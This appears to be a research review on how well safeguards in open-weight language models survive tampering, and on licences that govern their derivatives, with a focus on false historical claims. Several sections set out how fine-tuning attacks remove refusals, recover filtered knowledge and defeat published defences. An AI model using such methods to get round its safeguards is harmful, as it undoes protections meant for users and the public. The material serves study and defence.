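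A model that gives "May" a probability of 0.9 and "June" 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two options. TAR trains the model to keep its predictions on hazardous text spread almost evenly even after an attack, so that they are no better than guesses.

The researchers then attacked the finished model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning, and asked it multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. Guessing gives a score of 25%. LLMU in the table is an earlier method for removing knowledge from a model.

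| Version of Llama 3 | General knowledge, before attacks | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept attackers from recovering most of the biosecurity knowledge, but the model lost 12.6 points on general knowledge. The average loss over the three subjects was 10.6 points. A developer can choose a milder version by lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1. With that setting, general knowledge stayed at 62.5%, and the attacked model scored 39.9% on biosecurity.

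The training also requires considerable computation. For one subject, it includes 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, in 750 rounds of 64 steps each. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight data-centre graphics processors for a model of modest size, and they name the computation required as an obstacle to protecting larger models.

Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity version on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

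TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Here, the researchers defined L_TR to be low when the attacked model still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Refusals may be harder to protect because an attacker who wants expert knowledge has to restore many facts, while one who wants compliance only has to change a tendency.

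### Scrambling the processing of harmful text

A second family of methods changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text, so that they no longer support harmful answers. These methods do not simulate an attacker.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a LoRA correction on a second copy. They need one set of harmful texts and one of harmless texts. For a harmful text x_s, the loss is

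$$L_s = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big)$$

where h stands for the original model's activations and h′ for those of the copy in training. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so training turns the new activations away from the old ones. For a harmless text, a second loss measures the distance between h and h′ and keeps them close. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. When the finished model starts to write a harmful answer, its activations no longer carry what it needs to continue, and the answer breaks down.

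Circuit breakers reduce a model's ability very little. The Llama 3 model's conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and running the model takes no extra computation. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack.

None of those nine attacks fine-tuned the model. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned it, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 84.8% of the time, more often than with ordinary Llama 3. This is less surprising given that neither of the two losses measures anything about the model after someone has changed its weights. Circuit breakers may still help against people who use a model without modifying it, and researchers have also combined them with filtered training data.

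*Representation Noising* (2024) describes a related method designed from the start to resist fine-tuning. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the method's objective has three parts: making the model worse at predicting harmful text, preserving its performance on harmless tasks, and pushing its activations for harmful text towards random noise. Training works layer by layer, so that an attacker can't recover the harmful information from a layer it missed.

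How well this defence works depends heavily on how many harmful examples the developer has. Training on the same examples several times seemed to weaken it, so a developer who wants more protection has to collect more harmful text. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, the defence gave little protection, with harmful requests succeeding 74.5% of the time after fine-tuning. The model they tested was based on Llama 2, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with those for Llama 3.

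### TamperBench

Each of these teams chose its own attacks and its own measure of harm, so their results are hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six were fine-tuning meant to produce harmful behaviour, and one altered the model's activations as it ran. These are the tests that the University of Waterloo publicised.

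For each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. Among the trials that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10% of its original value, they kept the one that made the model most harmful. Without this limit, the search can produce models that comply with any request but are too impaired to give useful answers. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, for example, the test score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%.

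They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a separate language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on how far it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. A refusal scores close to 0 and a detailed, usable answer close to 1. A model's result is the average over many requests, so a result of 0.74 doesn't mean the model complied with 74% of them.

In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. The 21 included five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had defended with methods including TAR and circuit breakers. Hossain and colleagues used the weights those researchers had published.

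TAR did better than most: its worst case was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before an attack, it scored about 18% on the test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for undefended Llama 3. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. An attacker would have little reason to start from it when the undefended model can also be downloaded.

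The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models themselves and found that none withstood all the attacks while preserving the models' abilities. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' test scores to between 7% and 9%, and an attack still made those models harmful.

The results were better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data containing 2% harmful examples. This attack is closer to what might happen by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on a poorly cleaned dataset. A defence called Booster lowered the score of fine-tuned Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers adjusted its settings for this attack. On the base version of Llama 3, Booster lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

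Most of the tested models were small, but larger size offers no obvious protection. In a preliminary experiment, LoRA training on 64 harmful examples brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. The study covers only safeguards based on refusals, so it doesn't show how well a model would resist tampering if it had never learned the dangerous information.

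### Why resistance shrinks under outside testing

Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers test the defences, the best resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Some of this gap comes from the difference in units. One step usually processes a batch of examples, so 500 steps with eight examples each use 4,000 examples.

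Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found that an early version of TAR failed against one type of attack, and the model then scored 58.7% on biosecurity. When they added that type to the simulations, the score fell to 29.7%. A developer can therefore patch a known weakness before release, but anyone with the weights can look for an attack that the developer left out.

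TAR also shows how easily a test can overstate a defence's strength. Outside researchers led by Xiangyu Qi found that its resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to software that had ignored their random seeds, so their tests had reused orders already used in TAR's training. With the error corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and varied after that. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues note in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) that Qi's team also overturned earlier conclusions about TAR and representation noising by changing details such as the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the prompt format.

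#### Longer training

An attacker may only need to run the simulated attack for longer. TAR's objective covers the 64 steps that the developer simulates and doesn't constrain the model after 5,000 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulation from 8 to 64 steps, models trained with longer simulations resisted tampering for longer. But every extra step adds computing time to each of the developer's 750 rounds, and the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released model.

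Zloczower and colleagues found that, in 15 defences, nothing maintains the protective properties once an attacker starts to change the weights. Some of the defences keep a model safe under changes to its weights or activations up to a certain size. Some remove information from the activations the model has at release, and others simulate a short attack. A few tie harmful learning to a loss of general ability, so the attacker ends up with a broken model.

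To measure the effect, the researchers applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, which set the size of each update, for 72 runs in all.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The attack does not always reduce a model's general ability. With a defence called Vaccine, Llama 2's score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its general ability improved.

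The defences differed more than the count of 72 out of 72 suggests, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was much less capable than the undefended one from the start. The researchers ran each combination once, with a single set of harmful examples. They did not test circuit breakers, TAR or representation noising, although their explanation also applies to the last two.

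Even a defence that lasted for thousands of fine-tuning steps might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning for that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a greater obstacle, but they consider it unclear how much harder that would make an attack.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case before release

For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous the model could become without its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a skilled attacker who has millions of dollars' worth of computing time but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

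OpenAI researchers first fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests. The researchers then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields.

In biology, fine-tuning raised the scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and was one point ahead on the fourth. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two did about equally well. Other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1, already came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference, and no version of the model solved any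 simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing the model would add little risk, and this contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The method gives a developer a reason to release a model or hold it back even if no safeguard survives. But it can miss dangers that a better-equipped attacker would find. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training datasets were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and some results were noisy. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, which makes those models look less capable than they might become. They also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of small increases in danger can add up to a high level of risk even if no single release appears to matter.

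Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Whether these methods could protect historical claims

None of the papers discussed here reports separate results for historical claims. TAR's knowledge tests cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the other evaluations mostly use general collections of harmful requests, which may include a few requests for disinformation.

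Adapting the methods would be difficult because they all start with separate sets of harmful and harmless examples. Zou and colleagues see an advantage in circuit breakers because a developer needs to cover only "a well defined set" of harmful outputs, instead of every prompt that might lead to them. Experts can draw up such a set for some weapons knowledge, but false statements about history are too open-ended, since any true date can be replaced by countless wrong ones. Examples about the end of the war in Europe might do nothing to protect the date of a treaty.

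The two collections would also overlap. The false sentence "The war in Europe ended in June 1945" differs from the true one by one word, so the model's activations for the two are probably very similar. Circuit-breaker training would have to change the direction of the activations for the false sentence while preserving those for the true one. With a softened account, the training may have nothing to separate, because every sentence in the account can belong in the harmless collection.

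Another problem with TAR is that the developer would have to decide which facts a derivative must never learn. Suppose Meta had simulated an attacker who trains Llama 2 to give 1 October as the national day. A successful defence might have prevented the Taiwanese chatbot's error, but it would also have obstructed anyone building a chatbot for mainland China, where the date is correct. A model that resists new information about office-holders will also soon be out of date.

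OpenAI's approach doesn't need a fixed set, because the developer only has to test what a fine-tuned model can do. For false history, though, the answer is already known, since the models that Ortu and colleagues tested mostly wrote revisionist accounts on request, without any fine-tuning. Comparing a new model with existing ones would therefore almost always suggest that releasing it adds nothing.

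These methods might suit a small number of well-documented falsehoods, such as the standard claims of Holocaust deniers. Historians have catalogued and refuted these claims, so a developer could assemble examples, though the model would still have to quote them for teachers. But writing Holocaust denial requires no rare knowledge, so the safeguard would have to protect the model's tendency to refuse. TAR was much less effective at that than at restricting knowledge.

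## Filtering the training data, and why it does not carry over to historical claims

A developer can filter unwanted material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. Tamper-resistant training, by contrast, starts with a model that has already learned the material and tries to make it hard to recover. For hazardous scientific knowledge, filtering is the most durable safeguard researchers have found so far. It is much less promising for historical claims, because a model needs very little special knowledge to write false history.

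### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, set out to train models that lacked hazardous knowledge of biology but were otherwise normal. The work went as follows:

1. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on hazardous subjects and listed their specialised terms. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178.
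2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
3. A classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous. The researchers left out those that scored above a threshold.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model received the unfiltered text and the others received filtered versions, with some documents repeated to make up the same total.

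The keyword search takes little computation. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The classifier is slower and returns many of the harmless documents to the training data. Building and running the two filters took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

The standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology can overstate what a model has learned. Each question has four options, and always choosing the longest one gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a version that shows the model only the question, not the options, and compares the probabilities it gives to each answer. Random guessing gives 25% on both versions.

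| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the options were hidden, and their general ability hardly changed. But the keyword list alone removed more than 8% of all documents, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have effects standard tests don't measure.

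### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, and the researchers reported more than ten times the resistance provided by the best safeguards added after training.

Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly disabled circuit breakers. Someone who builds a customer-service chatbot from a filtered model therefore won't restore the missing knowledge by accident, because the new data doesn't contain it.

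Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still not much for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and a longer run would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the greater obstacle. The collection of papers and tests they used cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

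The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breakers made the models worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied abstract. They point out that a person who can find such a document can also read it, so the model may add little.

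### Larger and later tests

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on medical knowledge, a harmless substitute, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. The second method replaces each medical token with a placeholder and does not train the model on it.

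Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document removal. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in models trained on protein sequences.

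Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage from removing whole documents, the kind of filtering O'Brien's team used. They measured how much medical text a filtered model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as much text as a model treated with a standard method for unlearning after training, while a model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much. The two studies used different subjects and measures, but the comparison suggests that filtering does not always give the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*.

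A developer can also combine filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with updates that made medical text harder for the model to predict. In a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker trying to match the unfiltered model then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone.

### The contrary result from gpt-oss

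OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss with filters reused from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests, whose training data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing and tested them on biology. They expected gpt-oss to do worse, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

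This result contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less directly than it seems to. When a developer halves a dataset, a fact that appeared in a thousand documents may still appear in five hundred. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove every hazardous document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. It also trained otherwise similar models from scratch, whereas OpenAI compared two finished products that may have differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but may be sensitive to how a developer carries it out, and that developers publish too little detail for precise comparisons.

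Wallace and colleagues thought their result might be reassuring, because if training gpt-oss on less biology text had not made it noticeably weaker, an attacker might not gain much by adding more.

### Deliberately false documents as a safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether training a model on false information makes it harder to retrain than leaving the information out. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the hazardous papers with errors in them. One version changed numbers, names and technical terms in ways that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced the hazardous content with misplaced school-level biology. The researchers mixed these texts into the last stage of training.

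The false documents seemed to slow an attacker slightly on the multiple-choice test, but there was no convincing evidence that adding them worked better than filtering alone. On other tests, they were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

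They also suspect that the errors didn't form a coherent false picture, because the language model had rewritten each paper separately. If one paper gives a false value of 12 and another gives 40, training doesn't consistently make one wrong answer more probable. Slocum and colleagues, who successfully implanted false facts, based all the documents for each fact on one description, so the documents agreed with one another.

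This suggests that a consistent false account of history is more likely to implant a belief than many miscellaneous errors are. A government's official version of an event is often consistent already, because newspapers, textbooks and speeches repeat it. The failure of the false documents is therefore no reason to expect propaganda to fail as training data.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has worked less well on toxic (abusive or hateful) text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then gave every model the same safety training, fine-tuned each one on school mathematics problems, and counted how often harmful requests succeeded.

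| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model could not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it was never trained on any.

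*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to training data instead of filtering it out. The researchers added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for its abusive posts, to a clean dataset. With 10% of such text, the model's toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. But when they weakly shifted the model's activations away from toxicity as it ran, its score fell to 16.3, while the same shift lowered the score of the model trained on clean text only to 36.3. More toxic text had given the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. The benefit shrank when the share of toxic text went above 10%, and it was small when the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on good answers instead of shifting activations.

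O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both sets of results: filtering can remove knowledge but cannot reliably prevent a propensity. By knowledge they mean precise information that a model can learn only from a small part of its training data. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with a harmful request, does not require such information.

They tested this on two of Maini's models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model and its variants were only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and were much easier to mislead with examples of compliance in the prompt.

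Rathi and Radford offer a reason for the difference. A model that has never trained on medical text can distinguish it from other text because the medical words are unfamiliar. Toxic text consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless text, so those words stay familiar to the model even when toxic text is removed. They also found that models trained on data with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, while still answering other questions.

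The distinction remains a hypothesis. The evidence for it comes from models of different sizes, with different filters and measures of success, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their explanation as speculation. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes five of the same researchers, see a similar pattern in the wider literature. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to give durable protection, while filtering for simple propensities does not. They add that filtering has also failed for some narrow scientific topics, so the distinction between knowledge and propensity may not be the only one that affects whether filtering works.

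Pretraining can still influence a propensity if the developer adds material as well as removing it. Maini's team marked unsafe passages with a warning tag and used the tag to steer the finished model away from unsafe answers. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time if the tags had been present from pretraining onwards, compared with about 30% if the team had introduced them only during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can still undo this kind of training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a model that learned in pretraining to detect its own unsafe output and stop, but lost this behaviour after enough fine-tuning on data without such interruptions.

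### Why false history is closer to a propensity

None of these experiments tested data filtering as a defence against false historical claims, so the three-part argument below is an inference from their results.

First, denying an event requires no rare knowledge. The revisionist account of the Kyshtym disaster, in which a small industrial accident led to rumours of radiation, uses facts and phrases that occur in thousands of unrelated documents. A model could still write this account on request even if a developer filtered out every text that gives it. Removing all mention of Kyshtym would not prevent this, and it would leave the model unable to give the true account. The model might then make up a different account, as a model in Ortu and colleagues' test did when it described a burst dam.

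Second, the maker of a derivative can easily restore historical claims that the filter removed. Hazardous knowledge is hard to restore, largely because good training data is expensive and the information has to be correct. A false account of a treaty or a famine doesn't need to be accurate, and a language model can cheaply write thousands of documents asserting it. The maker can also put the false account in the standing instructions, where filtered models use information as readily as unfiltered ones.

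Third, removing revisionist text may leave a model less able to recognise it. A teacher may want a model to identify a denier's argument and explain what is wrong with it, which is hard if the argument was not in the training data. Rathi and Radford's success with refusals is little help here, because it depended on a whole subject being unfamiliar to the model. Their filtered models had trouble telling two branches of medicine apart, and a model that discusses the Holocaust but declines to deny it has to make a distinction within one subject.

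The filter would also have trouble making that distinction. Holocaust denial and scholarly rebuttals of it share names, places and often whole quotations, so a keyword list would flag both. A classifier might do better, but someone would have to label its training examples, and softened accounts would be the hardest to label.

Some falsehoods do resemble knowledge in that a model is unlikely to reproduce them unprompted if it never saw them. Examples are a forged document, which has exact wording, and an invented statistic, which has an exact value. Filtering could reduce such errors in the developer's own model. But forgeries and standard denialist texts are usually easy to find, so a person who wants them in a derivative can add them back.

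#### Rewriting the past to make it safe

Maini and colleagues tried to keep historical information in the training data by having a language model rewrite unsafe passages with context and explanation. They name the Holocaust as an event a model should still learn about. Models trained on the rewritten text performed about as well on general tests as those trained on raw web text.

One of their examples shows a risk of this approach. The original text is the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It gives the place and year, describes the bodies of three Black victims, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version opens with a parent telling a child that "some people in our country did very hurtful things to others" and mentioning racism. The opening doesn't name Duluth, give the year, or say that the victims were Black. Nothing in it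 is false, but a model that learned about the lynchings only from text like this would learn a softened account.

### Whether more true history would help

Pretraining does affect what a model says about the past, so adding more and better history should reduce the model's mistakes. This objection is probably right for the model as released. The models in Ortu and colleagues' test did much better on Germany than on Guinea, probably in part because English sources cover Guinea's history thinly.

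Better coverage should also give derivatives some protection. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts were harder to implant when they strongly contradicted what a model had already learned. This resistance could be enough to protect a company's chatbot from a few stray errors in its fine-tuning data. It might also have helped CKIP's chatbot if Llama 2 had seen far more text about Taiwan's national day, though the converted mainland data would still have pushed it toward mainland answers.

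The protection is weakest against someone who wants a false answer. The same models that answered neutral questions about well-documented events fairly well gave mostly non-factual answers when pressed for the revisionist version, and DeepSeek R1 withheld information it had. A model that has learned the true account can still fail to give it, and the maker of a derivative can use further training to change how often that happens.

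## Licences, hosting platforms and the tracing of derivatives

Tamper-resistant training and filtered data do not give a developer lasting control over what a derivative generates about the past. The remaining controls lie outside the weights. A developer can attach a licence to the model, offer a filter to run alongside it, or ask a hosting platform to remove a derivative. Outsiders can also examine a derivative to identify which model it came from and, in some cases, what its maker trained it on.

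### The Llama 2 licence

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, alter and redistribute the model free of charge. A person accepts the terms by clicking a button, or simply by using or distributing any part of the model. The maker of a derivative owns the changes they make, but has several duties:

- They must give a copy of the agreement to anyone who receives the model or a derivative from them.
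- They must include a text file with a one-sentence copyright notice in every copy of the Llama materials they distribute.
- They must obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy.
- They may not use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except derivatives of Llama 2.
- They need a separate licence if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model.

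The copyright notice goes to people who download the files. Someone who talks to a chatbot on a website may never see it.

The acceptable use policy contains no rule about history. It forbids people to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", for example by creating or promoting disinformation or defamatory content, so an accidental error is probably not a breach. Nothing suggests that the makers of the Taiwanese chatbot, for instance, meant to deceive anyone.

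A government that trained a derivative to deny a massacre would probably break Meta's rule, but Meta would have to show intent. Intent is hard to show if the maker believes the false account, and harder still if the derivative only leaves out the worst facts. The policy also requires makers to disclose "any known dangers" of their system to users, but it is debatable whether a tendency to give wrong dates counts as a danger.

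If someone breaks Meta's licence agreement, Meta may terminate it, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. If they had released a derivative, people who already downloaded it appear to hold their copies under their own agreements with Meta, which the breach does not end.

It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program, not a human author, sets the numbers. Without copyright, Meta would have to rely mainly on contract law, and a person who got the files from someone other than Meta could argue that they never agreed to the licence.

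### Later Llama licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT

Meta's later licences put more emphasis on credit. The Llama 3 licence of April 2024 required products to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" and derivatives to have names beginning with "Llama 3". In July 2024 the Llama 3.1 licence shortened these to "Built with Llama" and "Llama". It also dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models, as kemitchell (2024) points out in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. Instead, a model trained on Llama's outputs must carry the name too. Meta kept the naming rule for Llama 3.2 and in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

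| Licence | Rules on what people may do with the model | Credit that a derivative must give |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Use policy forbids intentional deception. No improving other language models. | Copyright notice |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Use policy forbids intentional deception. | Copyright notice, "Built with Llama", and a name beginning with "Llama" |
| OpenRAIL-M | A list of forbidden uses, which derivatives must keep | Copy of the licence and existing notices |
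| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | None | Copy of the licence, existing notices, and a notice in each changed file |
| MIT (DeepSeek R1) | None | Copyright and licence notice |

The naming rule helps a user identify a derivative's parent, but not what the maker changed. According to the copy of its terms on Hugging Face, Apache 2.0 requires a notice in any file the maker has altered. "This file has been changed" is enough, and the maker doesn't have to describe the training data.

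OpenRAIL-M is a family of licences for AI models. According to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licences, makers of derivatives may release them on different terms, but those terms must include at least the same restrictions on use. One widely used version forbids spreading verifiably false information for the purpose of harming others. This is more specific than Meta's policy, but it also depends on the maker's purpose.

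A developer who adds such restrictions can't call the model open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. A ban on propaganda restricts a field of endeavour, even if few people would object to the ban.

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no such restrictions. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) calls this a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, also welcomed the lack of commercial restrictions but noted that Meta had released only the weights and not the training data or code.

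The model card for Muse Glimmer, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, still includes a reference to a usage policy and a request that developers do their own safety testing. Neither is a condition of Apache 2.0, so a person who ignores them probably keeps their licence. The Linux Foundation's draft OpenMDW licence, written specifically for models, is just as permissive. It places no restrictions on a model's outputs, according to Mondaq's *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses*.

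The weights of Meta's much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, come instead under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", according to Meta's 15 October announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Developers may still fine-tune the model and distil smaller ones from it.

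The revenue threshold does not regulate what derivatives say, but it means that Meta will know which large companies host the model commercially and could in principle ask them to moderate derivatives. A person who runs a derivative at home would be unaffected.

### How licence terms disappear

A licence can influence the maker of a second or third derivative only if it is still attached when they download their copy. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) grouped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into families, using the parents that makers had declared. Licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones or towards copyleft, which requires derivatives to stay under the same open terms. These changes often violated the parent's licence. Model descriptions also became shorter from one generation to the next, and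 more of them came from templates.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows models into the software that uses them, covering 1.6 million models and 140,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the developers dropped the restrictive clauses by putting the application under a permissive licence.

DeepSeek built one of its distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from Llama 3.1, whose licence requires a derivative's name to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek put the word near the end and released the weights under the MIT licence, noting that Llama 3.1 was originally licensed under Meta's terms. Someone who reads only the licence label would not learn that Meta's use policy may still apply.

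A derivative's terms can also be stricter than the original model's. According to a file on Hugging Face, one Llama 2 derivative comes under both Meta's agreement and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.

Losing a ban on disinformation probably changes little about what derivatives say about history, since people who spread propaganda are unlikely to obey it. Losing notices and descriptions may matter more. If the maker of a third-generation model doesn't know that the first-generation model was trained on mainland Chinese dialogue data, they have no reason to test their own model's answers about Taiwan.

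### Whether developers enforce their licences

Meta has acted to control who distributes its weights. In March 2023, after the weights of the original LLaMA leaked, it sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded them. There seems to be no widely reported case of Meta ending a licence because of what a derivative said. Academia Sinica withdrew the Taiwanese chatbot after public criticism.

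In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military model, ChatBIT, from an early Llama model. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it had no way to enforce that policy by taking the model from the researchers.

Enforcement is probably most effective against companies and universities that a lawsuit or bad publicity could harm. They are also the most likely to correct a false answer when someone points it out. Meta's developer guidance allows people to fine-tune Llama for languages it doesn't officially support, as long as they follow the licence and the use policy.

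### Llama Guard and other optional filters

Meta also publishes Llama Guard, a separate model that checks conversations. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they made the first version by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A deployer, meaning the person or company that runs a chatbot, uses it as follows:

1. The deployer's software gives Llama Guard a list of forbidden categories and the user's question.
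2. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and in the second case names the category.
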